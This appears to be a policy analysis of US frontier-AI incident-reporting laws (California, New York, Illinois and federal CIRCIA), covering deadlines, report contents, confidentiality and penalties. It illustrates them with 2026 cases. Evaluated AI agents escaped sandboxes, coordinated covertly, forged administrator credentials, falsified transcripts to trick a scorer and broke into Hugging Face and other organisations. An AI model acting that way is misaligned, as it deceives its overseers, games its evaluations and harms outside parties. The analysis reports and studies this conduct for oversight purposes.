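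The need to contain an incident is a stronger objection to the 72-hour limit, but it is weaker if the first report can be brief and provisional. Both laws allow this by letting developers amend a report when they learn more. In the invented case, the developer could tell DIGIT by day 13 that a model had run hidden jobs and falsified its logs, and that it was still assessing the danger. It could send its full analysis after day 20. If the lawyers had instead concluded that the episode did not qualify, the developer could have amended the report to explain why, and DIGIT would have received one false alarm.

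New York's ban on false or misleading statements exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. This exemption should cover an honest early report that later evidence contradicts.

Hochul's December memorandum would also have let developers describe the limits of what they knew when an unaffiliated company had modified the model involved. The enacted Section 1422 has no such clause, but it does not prevent developers from including the same caveat.

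Both states make amended reports optional, which is a weakness. Under these provisions, a developer that discovers on day 30 that its first report understated the danger may correct it but does not have to. A state that wanted quick first reports and accurate final ones could require the update.

### Illinois's deadline

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The act adopts New York's 72-hour limit but only one of its two starting points. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the time runs from "learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Because the act does not separately mention a determination, the developer in the invented case could not justify reporting on day 23 by counting from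 its determination, as it might in New York. It could still argue that it learned the necessary facts later, but otherwise its report would be due on day 13.

Developers in Illinois report to both the state attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The law also has a 24-hour rule for imminent risks of death or serious injury, which law firms describe slightly differently. Morrison Foerster treats it as a separate notice to police or a public safety agency. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written about the bill, says the deadline shortens to 24 hours and the recipient changes. A developer that took McDermott's description literally might call the police and then not file the 72-hour report.

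National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) lists 1 January 2028 as the start date for incident reporting under Illinois's law, and 1 January 2027 for disclosure statements and the ban on false statements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also gives 2028 for incident reports. Several news reports, including those from Infobae and The Paypers, give the start of 2027 as the law's effective date, but that is true of only some provisions. New York's deadline will have applied for a year when Illinois's begins.

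### The federal deadline for cyber incidents

The federal rule that most resembles New York's comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). Congress passed the act after a series of attacks, including the 2021 ransomware attack on the fuel supplier Colonial Pipeline. The rule will require organisations in 16 sectors, such as energy, water, healthcare and information technology, to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred.

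CIRCIA also has a 24-hour deadline, but it applies to ransom payments to hackers rather than danger to life, and the time starts when the organisation pays. Unlike the state laws, CIRCIA will also require organisations to update their reports as new information arrives, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

These duties are not yet in force. CISA (2024) published a proposed rule and invited comments until 3 June 2024. It missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 and its own targets of May and September 2026. Industry groups objected to the rule's cost, scope and overlap with other reporting duties. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, called the draft "not good", but members of the Republican-controlled House Appropriations Committee urged CISA to finish promptly. More than 1,200 people took part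 in four days of public meetings in June 2026, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026).

CISA sent the final CIRCIA rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk reports that the review was still pending on 11 November, and the National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027. The rule imposes no reporting duty until then, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

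| Law | Main deadline | What starts the time | 24-hour duty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | A determination or facts supporting reasonable belief | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Starts 1 January 2027 |
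| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Facts supporting reasonable belief | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Incident reporting starts 1 January 2028 |
| Federal CIRCIA | 72 hours | Reasonable belief | Ransom payments | Awaiting a final rule |

Other American rules differ in the same way over when the time starts. New York's financial regulator already gives the companies it supervises 72 hours to report certain cybersecurity events, starting when the company determines that the event meets the threshold, as Secure Controls Framework's *What is the 72-hour reporting rule under NY DFS Part 500?* explains. Listed companies must report to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four days of making their own determination, according to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*. New York's AI law combines the determination used in these rules with the reasonable belief used in CIRCIA.

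CIRCIA may apply to some AI developers because information technology is one of its sectors, but the final rule will determine who is covered. CIRCIA counts a substantial loss of confidentiality as an incident, even if no one is injured. A covered developer might therefore have to report a theft of model weights to CISA even when neither California nor New York would require a report.

In both states, a developer can satisfy its incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that OES or DIGIT has designated as substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. CIRCIA in its proposed form probably would not qualify, because the federal standard must be intended to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk, and CIRCIA deals with cyber incidents in general and has no 24-hour notice for threats to life. If either state designated a federal rule, a developer that chose to follow it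 and then missed the federal deadline would also violate state law.

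## What a report must say, who may read it and what a missed deadline costs

The incident report that a developer must file can be very short. Both states require the receiving office to set up a reporting system that covers four items. The wording is the same in the text of California's section 22757.13 on Counsel Stack and in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026):

1. the date of the incident;
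2. the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
3. a "short and plain statement" describing it;
4. whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

### A specimen report

Suppose a developer discovers that a model managing its training computers has run hidden jobs and falsified the logs, as in the earlier example. If the developer includes only the four items, its report might read:

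> The incident began on 1 February 2027. One of our frontier models ran jobs that our monitoring software did not cover and wrote false log entries to hide them. The incident qualifies because the model deceived us to subvert our monitoring, outside any evaluation, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. We were using the model internally at the time.

An official who reads this report learns that something serious has happened, but learns little about how dangerous the model is. The report leaves out the model's name, what the hidden jobs did and whether the model is still running. It contains no test scores, so the official cannot tell whether the model is better at hacking or biology than its predecessor. It also leaves out which safeguards were in place, why they failed and what the developer has changed since.

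The developer's answer to the second item could provide some of this information. The specimen mostly repeats the statutory definition, and an official could fairly object that it states a conclusion without giving a reason. A fuller answer would explain why the risk increased, for example because the same model can break into well-defended networks. But neither statute specifies how much detail the developer must give.

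The four items also do not include the date the developer discovered the incident, although both deadlines depend on what the developer knew and when. If the specimen arrived on 14 February, officials would know that the incident had begun 13 days earlier, but not whether the developer had known about it for three days or twelve. They therefore could not tell whether the New York report was on time.

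Officials can ask follow-up questions, but New York's RAISE Act does not expressly require a large frontier developer to answer them. It does require the developer to name three contacts in its disclosure statement, the first of whom is responsible for receiving inquiries from DIGIT and other public bodies. California's reporting section has no clause about follow-up questions.

### California's procedure

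Developers file their California reports through a secure portal, which also accepts internal-use risk summaries. Cal OES links to the portal from its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The center, part of Cal OES, helps public bodies in the state defend their computer systems.

OES must review every incident report from a developer. The reporting section sets no time limit for the review and does not specify what OES should do with its conclusions. It also does not give OES the power to order a developer to repair a safeguard or stop using a model.

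OES or the state's Attorney General may send a report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security or the developer's cybersecurity. The statute doesn't require them to share reports, so a report may never leave OES, although CalMatters says that legislators and the Governor will receive them.

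Journalists and other members of the public cannot obtain the reports through the California Public Records Act. They will have to rely on an annual summary of the incidents OES has reviewed. OES must send it to the Legislature and the Governor, and the first one is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports.

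The summary must be anonymised and aggregated, and it must omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. CalMatters suggests that it may clarify how capable AI is of attacking infrastructure or acting without human direction, but it will not name the models involved. Because the law covers so few developers, OES may find it hard to describe an incident without revealing whose it was. In a year with one or two reports, the summary might give little more than the number of reports.

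### DIGIT's staff and powers

New York's reports will go to DIGIT, an office that is still hiring. Hochul proposed it in January 2026 as a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance", according to the National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026). Its planned work also included online safety, social media and chatbots. Infobae reports that the state opened DIGIT's portal on 10 November 2026 so that large developers could register before the RAISE Act takes effect.

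In September, Hochul announced the appointment of Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act. He is DIGIT's first full-time employee. He had been general counsel and head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security and compliance company, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. The state budgeted $10.4 million for computer systems and staff to carry out the act but had not announced how large the office would be. WRFA, a radio station in western New York, reports that experts elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services were already working on the act and that DIGIT would add full-time staff over the following weeks and months.

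DIGIT will also have help from a new state research centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers. Its announced tasks do not include investigating incidents, but its engineers could help DIGIT with technical questions about a report.

DIGIT has a broad power to make rules, but OES can make rules under California's reporting section only to recognise equivalent federal standards. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, DIGIT may consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency, such as "post-critical safety incident information". DIGIT could therefore require a second report with the test scores and the account of failed safeguards that the specimen omits.

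DIGIT also has more freedom than California's officials to share what it receives. It may send reports to "other governmental entities" after considering factors such as the severity of the incident and any continuing danger, and it must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. California's officials must take trade secrets and security into account, but DIGIT can choose whether to do so. It can share internal-use risk summaries on the same terms.

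The phrase "other governmental entities" is not limited to New York's own agencies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. This would help states without a reporting law, but it would carry some risk of disclosure. New York's exemption from public records requests cannot bind another state or a federal agency, so the recipient's records laws would apply to its copies.

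When Hochul signed the first version of the act, its sponsors listed wider access to incident reports as one of its advantages over California's law, according to the New York State Senate. Under the amended act, only officials get this wider access. The public cannot request the reports in either state, and in New York will have to wait until 2028 for DIGIT's first annual report. Like California's, that report must include anonymised information about incidents. It must also include any changes to the act that DIGIT recommends and anything else DIGIT considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, which could include dangers that no incident report had mentioned.

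### Reports from the public and from workers

Anyone can report a suspected critical safety incident to either state. Outsiders may know about an incident before the developer does, for example when a hospital treats someone a model has injured. Both offices may review reports from the public but do not have to. Their annual reports need only cover incidents they have reviewed, so an unreviewed tip might never become public.

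Workers can also report to the state attorneys general. In California, reports from protected whistleblowers are exempt from records requests. In New York, Attorney General Letitia James urged people in the industry to report dangerous or illegal conduct in an alert issued in September 2026. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG's Whistleblower Push* says they can use a secure, confidential portal. These tips may be the only way a state learns of an incident that harmed nobody outside the company and that the developer chose not to report.

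### Complying through a federal rule

A developer that wants to follow a designated federal standard instead of the state's must first declare that intent to OES or DIGIT. The standard can be a guidance document, which federal law may not require anyone to follow. A developer that declares its intent to follow such guidance would be bound by it under state law.

New York requires the developer to send DIGIT a copy of each federal report when it files the original. California has no such requirement, and it allows OES to designate a federal standard that does not provide for reports to the state. OES could therefore miss incidents that it would otherwise have reviewed and included in its annual summary.

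### Penalties

Each state's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer that fails to report an incident. The table's maximum penalties come from Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* for California, and from Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) and the Senate's text for New York.

| Failure | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| A large frontier developer does not report an incident | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one |
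| A smaller frontier developer does not report an incident | No penalty in SB 53 | No penalty in the RAISE Act |
| A large frontier developer does not file a disclosure statement | No such duty | $1,000 a day |

Neither law fines smaller developers for a missed report, so a well-funded start-up with little revenue could conceal an incident without risking these penalties. Mondaq notes that New York's attorney general also has broad civil authority to address violations of law, which she might try to use against a smaller developer. Private citizens cannot sue under the RAISE Act, and only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties.

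The fines are small for the companies that would pay them. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, takes in about $1.4 million a day. California's maximum fine is less than one day of that revenue, and New York's maximum for a repeated violation is a little more than two days. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, earlier versions of the RAISE Act set fines of $10 million and $30 million, and Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million.

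Both laws base the penalty on the severity of the violation. New York provides for a daily fine for a missing disclosure statement, but neither state does so for a late incident report. A large developer that has already missed the deadline therefore has only a weak financial reason to report next week rather than next year. Hiding the incident could increase the penalties if it led to further violations, because both states also penalise large developers for materially false statements about catastrophic risk and for failing to follow their own safety frameworks, including the procedures for incidents.

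In New York, DIGIT can impose the daily fine itself after a hearing, but only the attorney general can bring a case over a missed incident report. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) unit to lead this work. It will be part of her office's Economic Justice Division and give technical advice to investigators elsewhere in the office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Its first head will be Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in that division, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

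ASSET appears to be the first state enforcement team to work only on AI, according to The Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). But it was still recruiting lawyers in November, and it will also enforce laws on companion chatbots, data security and intimate images. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher and a lead author on the California working group's report, told CalMatters that SB 53's effect would depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and their resources. The effect of New York's law will probably depend heavily on its enforcers and their resources too.

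### Does confidentiality make developers more candid?

The main argument for confidentiality is that developers will disclose more if competitors, journalists and opposing lawyers cannot request the reports. To explain why a case of deception qualifies, a developer must state that its model has materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. If that admission were public, the company's lawyers might advise it to interpret the definition narrowly and file nothing. Publishing some details would also be dangerous, because an exact account of how a model evaded its monitoring could help hackers or other models do the same.

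Confidentiality does not protect a developer from the state, however. DIGIT must consider sending reports to New York's attorney general, and neither law's reporting section bars the New York or California attorney general from using a report as evidence that the developer broke its own safety framework. A developer that mainly fears a state lawsuit therefore gains little from the exemption and may still write only the minimum the law requires, which the specimen illustrates.

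The harm to the public is considerable. A hospital that uses a developer's models would not learn from either office that one of the models had deceived the developer. Independent researchers could not check the developer's explanation, and voters could not judge whether officials had responded well. California's annual summary would also come late. If OES reviewed an incident in January 2027, just after finishing its first summary, the next summary would not be due until January 2028.

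The case for secrecy is much stronger for technical details than for basic facts. A notice giving the developer's name, the date and the category of incident would help customers ask the right questions without showing anyone how to defeat a safeguard. Some developers might report less readily if they knew a notice would follow, but the state could reduce this problem by delaying publication until the developer had contained the danger. New York may be able to do this without new legislation, because DIGIT may consider additional publication requirements, expressly including those for information about what happens after an incident.

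## How the definition and the deadlines fared in the agent break-ins of 2026

SB 53 faced its first large test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a model that uses software tools to pursue a task over many steps. California officials said the attack did not have to be reported. About two weeks later, outside investigators published evidence that casts doubt on that answer. The case also shows how New York's shorter deadline might have worked if the RAISE Act had been in force.

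### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking to measure the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many of the agents assigned to them looked for ways to cheat, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, a research group.

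About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some of them reached the internet, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They entered its servers using flaws in its software and login details that people had left exposed online, then downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI says it has found no sign of broad access to customer data.

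The main events were:

- 11–13 July: the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's working systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had attacked it. It did not know which model was responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
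- 19 July: a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems. OpenAI did not yet connect it with Hugging Face.
- 20 July: OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

These dates come mainly from OpenAI's August technical report. They show that OpenAI linked its agents to the attack a week after it ended and four days after the victim made it public.

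OpenAI's first announcement was quick but partly wrong or incomplete. OpenAI (2026) initially described one of the models as "pre-release", but explained on 28 July that it was an internal research prototype the company had never intended to release. In the announcement, OpenAI also said the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI could still give a useful account within a day and correct it afterwards, which supports the case for short deadlines with provisional first reports.

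### The answer from OES

Two committees of the California Assembly held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity on 10 August. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of OES, whether developers had sent any reports through the SB 53 portal. Snow said that OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold", according to CalMatters' transcript.

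Snow did not explain which part of the definition the attack failed to meet. Bauer-Kahan then listed the requirements as she understood them, including injury or death to 50 people or $1 billion in damage. Neither mentioned the deception category, which requires no harm. The hearing's background paper, the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), also left it out, describing reportable incidents as those that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

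OES may have privately considered whether deception made the incident reportable and decided it did not, but it has since added little to its public explanation. On 9 September, the San Francisco news site Mission Local quoted an OES spokesperson as saying that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it does not settle whether this incident was reportable.

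At the hearing, OpenAI's witness, John Lindsay, declined to give a "categorical legal or policy classification" of the event because the company was still investigating. He noted that terms such as "loss of control" have both technical and legal meanings, and offered to return to the committee's questions after the investigation. OES had already given its answer, although OpenAI held nearly all the evidence.

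### Did the agents' conduct meet the definition?

The three categories that require harm almost certainly do not apply. No one is known to have been hurt, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the financial damage as limited. The article, written in July, tests the attack against the deception category and finds it uncertain whether the attack meets each requirement.

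They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI, since the agents tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the agents might simply have used every available means to complete the task. Public accounts in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.

According to METR's report of 26 August, agents extensively researched how to falsify, edit or delete the transcripts that recorded their actions. They developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the agent ran another, and about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined contained false entries of this kind. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary with the same title as the full report, adds that the agents altered some logs of their activity. The transcripts did not come from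 those logs, and the investigators did not see the agents successfully change the original records.

It is less clear that the agents deceived OpenAI itself. They were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer, which they assumed would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. METR believes OpenAI had never set up that check. Greenblatt reports that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the most serious exceptions, an agent proposed a malicious change to some software and described it misleadingly.

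OpenAI could argue, though weakly, that fooling a computer program is not the same as deceiving a developer. OpenAI used the scorer to find out what its models could do, so a false score would have misled the company. Someone who sends a forged invoice to a firm's payment software has deceived the firm, even if no employee reads the invoice. It also should not matter that the check the agents were trying to defeat did not exist, because the statutes require only that a model use deceptive techniques.

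The deception must also have served to subvert OpenAI's controls or monitoring. The falsified transcripts are a good example of deception, but the agents produced them to get a better score, and hiding from OpenAI's security staff does not seem to have been the main aim. OpenAI's own report describes a case where deception and control are more closely linked. Agents forged administrator credentials, which OpenAI's software accepted, and gained power over a system that was supposed to restrict them. But false credentials are common in hacking. If they always count as deception, the category covers many of the break-ins that a model might carry out against its developer, which may be more than the legislatures intended.

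#### The exception for evaluations

The attack began during an evaluation, and people disagree about whether SB 53 therefore excludes it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concludes that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". Arnold and Llerena think the exception arguably does not apply, because ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking on a specific task in a controlled environment, and they had seen nothing to suggest that OpenAI had planned for an attack on a real company.

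A reasonable argument supports KQED's reading. OpenAI wrote that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". A lawyer could argue that a test that encourages models to defeat security controls is designed to elicit that behavior, no matter who owns the controls.

Arnold and Llerena's reading fits the text better, because the exception refers to deceiving the developer, not to hacking. ExploitGym gave the agents specific programs to attack, which did not include OpenAI's research network or its records. OpenAI calls the agents' actions "unintended" and says the test was meant to measure whether a model could exploit a weakness itself, without finding the answer another way.

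KQED also describes an April test of Mythos, an Anthropic model. A researcher set a preliminary version the challenge of escaping from a sealed-off computer system and sending a message. If the model had deceived Anthropic to get out, the company could have argued much more persuasively here that the test was designed to elicit such behaviour. But the model then went beyond the challenge and found a way to the wider internet. The exception might not have covered deception at that stage, in which case Anthropic would have had to report it.

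#### Whether the risk of catastrophe increased

Arnold and Llerena think the last requirement is the hardest to meet. Autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in AI, and an attack that caused little damage and no injuries is far from a catastrophe.

The statutory definition of catastrophic risk gives a stronger argument for reporting, because it includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control. OpenAI's agents did both, and the company they attacked had professional security staff. OpenAI wrote that the agents' abilities "represent a critical shift in the security landscape", which is hard to reconcile with a claim that the risk had not materially increased. One of the outside investigators called the incident "a major warning shot" in a personal post for the blog Planned Obsolescence.

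OpenAI's first reply is that it had removed safeguards that its customers' models have. It later found that using ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. But the risk from internal use remains, because the model ran there without those safeguards, and the definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's use of its own models.

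The second reply is better. The deception has to happen "in a manner that demonstrates" increased risk, and the false transcript entries investigators saw were small tests that a reader could easily notice. The agents' skill at hacking was much more alarming than their skill at lying. If the forged credentials do not count as deception, OpenAI can reasonably argue that the remaining deception demonstrated very little increased risk.

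METR's findings strengthen the case that OpenAI had a duty to report, but they don't prove it. They resolve July's main factual doubt about deception, but not the legal doubts about the deception's target and its connection with catastrophic risk. A cautious developer would have filed a report anyway. The four required items fit in a short paragraph, and OpenAI had already published most of the information.

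### When reports would have been due

If the attack qualified and the reporting period started on 20 July, OpenAI's report to OES was due on 4 August. If the RAISE Act had been in force, the company's report to DIGIT would have been due on 23 July. OpenAI made a public statement before both dates, but that was not a report to either office. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. The 24-hour rule would not have applied, because the attack did not put anyone in physical danger.

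But OpenAI had noticed related behaviour much earlier. On about 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal software service to exchange messages and explore the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service failed, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it.

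The table gives the due dates that would have applied if both laws had been in force and each event had been a critical safety incident that OpenAI discovered on the date shown.

| What OpenAI learned | Date | California report due | New York report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents were using a message board and reaching the internet | About 26 May | About 10 June | About 29 May |
| Agents in a test were exchanging messages and exploring the network | 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
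| Agents had taken control of an internal software service | 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |
| Agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 20 July | 4 August | 23 July |

On the known facts, OpenAI probably had nothing it was required to report in May. The Hugging Face attack had not happened yet, so the detection in May matters only if the conduct the team saw was itself a critical safety incident. OpenAI could not have relied on the exception for evaluations, because it says the early events that month took place in training runs. But its account does not describe any attempt to deceive staff at that stage. The agents built the message board with credentials OpenAI had given them and left their messages in plain text.

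The events that OpenAI uncovered on 5 July are a stronger candidate, because agents had forged credentials to take control of the service. If they qualified as a critical safety incident, New York's report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and California's on 20 July, a week after it ended.

Filing an early report would not necessarily have prevented the attack, since OES could not have ordered OpenAI to stop its tests. Preparing the report might have helped more. OpenAI writes that in early July the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". The company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. If staff had been required to decide by 8 July whether to notify the state, those leaders might have asked more questions before or soon after the tests restarted.

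Both laws leave open whose knowledge starts the reporting period, and the same passage shows why that matters. People at OpenAI knew about the message board in May and again in June, but the leaders responsible for responding did not understand its importance. If only the leaders' knowledge counts, a developer could have more time to report simply because its staff communicate badly.

No independent investigator has established what OpenAI knew at each point. METR's agreement with the company did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, and nearly all of the transcripts dated from 7 to 13 July. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that it was still "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". California's deadline depends on the answer, and the public record on this point rests on OpenAI's own account. Attorney General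 Rob Bonta has announced an investigation, which may produce a fuller account.

Deception may also take longer to establish than either deadline allows. The investigators first arrived at OpenAI's offices on 29 July, nine days after the company had traced the attack. New York's deadline would already have passed, and California's was six days away. They published their findings on 26 August, 37 days after the attack was traced. METR acknowledges that a full investigation, including whether agents took active steps to deceive people, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. METR also suggests narrower initial investigations that would provide basic facts sooner.

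OpenAI could therefore have argued that it did not discover a case of deception until it had studied the transcripts in August. A rule that made the break-in itself reportable would have avoided this problem, because OpenAI knew about it on 20 July. Arnold and Llerena make a similar criticism of the definition. Officials need a report to find out whether a model deceived its developer, but the law requires one only if the developer already has reason to think that it did.

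### The other break-ins

Other incidents became public in the following weeks. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its test logs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Its witness at the August hearing, Kyla Guru, said the models had not broken out of a sandbox. An outside company that ran the tests had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, although they had been told they had no access.

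Anthropic's cases are easier to classify than OpenAI's. Guru did not describe any deception of Anthropic, and the models used a connection that people had left open. One incident involved a model below the frontier threshold, so neither law would have covered that incident even if someone had been injured.

The table compares the cases with at least some public dates. The April date comes from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the German case comes from Mission Local.

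| Case | When it happened | When the developer knew | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents use unauthorised message boards during training | From May | About 26 May | Early August, in a conference talk by OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents take control of an internal software service | 26 June to 4 July | First alert on 27 June, full extent on 5 July | August |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
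| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April | Between 21 and 30 July | 30 July |
| Agents linked to OpenAI hijack a German website | May | Not stated in Mission Local's account | 4 September, in a Reuters report |

The delay between an event and its disclosure ranged from just over a week to more than three months. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack faster than the others, but it had little choice because the victim had already announced the attack and was investigating it. The public waited longer when only OpenAI's own systems were affected. It learned of the message boards about ten weeks after OpenAI's staff first noticed them.

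Anthropic's delay had a different cause. The company published its findings within nine days of OpenAI's announcement but had not noticed some of the breaches for months. A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped, because the reporting period would not have started until Anthropic noticed the breaches. A duty to search test logs regularly might have revealed them sooner.

These cases cannot show how often models break into outside systems, because they include only incidents that a developer, a victim or a journalist disclosed. The delays in the table are probably shorter than the true average for the same reason, since any incident from early 2026 that is still secret already has a longer delay than most of those listed. KQED warned in July that silence from other developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, did not mean they had had no such incidents. Meta disclosed one soon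 afterwards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Even a few cases are enough to show that a leading developer can fail to notice that its models have entered another organisation's systems, and that staff can see warning signs without the company acting on them. They also show that one company's disclosure can help another. Anthropic found its three cases because OpenAI had published an account of the attack. If OpenAI had reported the attack only to OES, in confidence, Anthropic might not have searched its logs.

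### Evidence on compliance

Snow told the hearing that officials had learned of the break-ins from voluntary public statements, not from reports the law required. He added that OES had since briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53 and planned further meetings. Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also thought the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more useful to the state than anything it would receive under the act.

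No developer or official appears to have confirmed publicly that anyone has filed a critical safety incident report in California. Snow answered Bauer-Kahan's question about the portal without saying yes or no. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence that the portal is empty, because the reports are confidential and the first annual summary from OES is not yet due. An empty portal could mean that developers had illegally concealed incidents, or that no incident had met the law's narrow definition.

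Outsiders can check some of SB 53's other duties more easily because developers must publish their safety frameworks. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework required, according to Fortune (2026). The group could compare OpenAI's published commitments with what the company appeared to have done. It could not do the same for incident reports, because neither the reports nor most of the events behind them are public.

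## What short-timeline forecasters want disclosed before any harm

**Short-timeline forecasters** think transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, is likely within a few years. They want developers to disclose when their best models become much more capable, even if the models have behaved perfectly. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known of these forecasters, worked on governance at OpenAI and now runs the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*.

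### The worry about internal models

Developers use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Policy commentator Dave Kasten, quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, says the US government learned of the model about a month after its internal release.

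The delay may often be longer. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically pass between a new capability first existing and its announcement. The length of software task that models can complete doubles roughly every seven months, according to an August 2026 report by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. Even at that rate, which is at the slow end of recent estimates, an internal model nine months ahead of a developer's public models could handle tasks about two and a half times as long.

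The difference could grow much larger if models speed up the developer's own research. A model that writes code and runs experiments well helps its developer build a better model sooner, and the better model helps even more with the next one. If this process cut the doubling time to one month, nine months of secrecy would hide a roughly 500-fold increase from officials, who would still be judging the risks by the models on sale.

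Nobody knows whether progress will accelerate that much. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter based partly on the claim that their companies were close to fully automating AI research. IFP found some empirical support for the claim but only limited evidence that partial automation was already speeding up overall progress.

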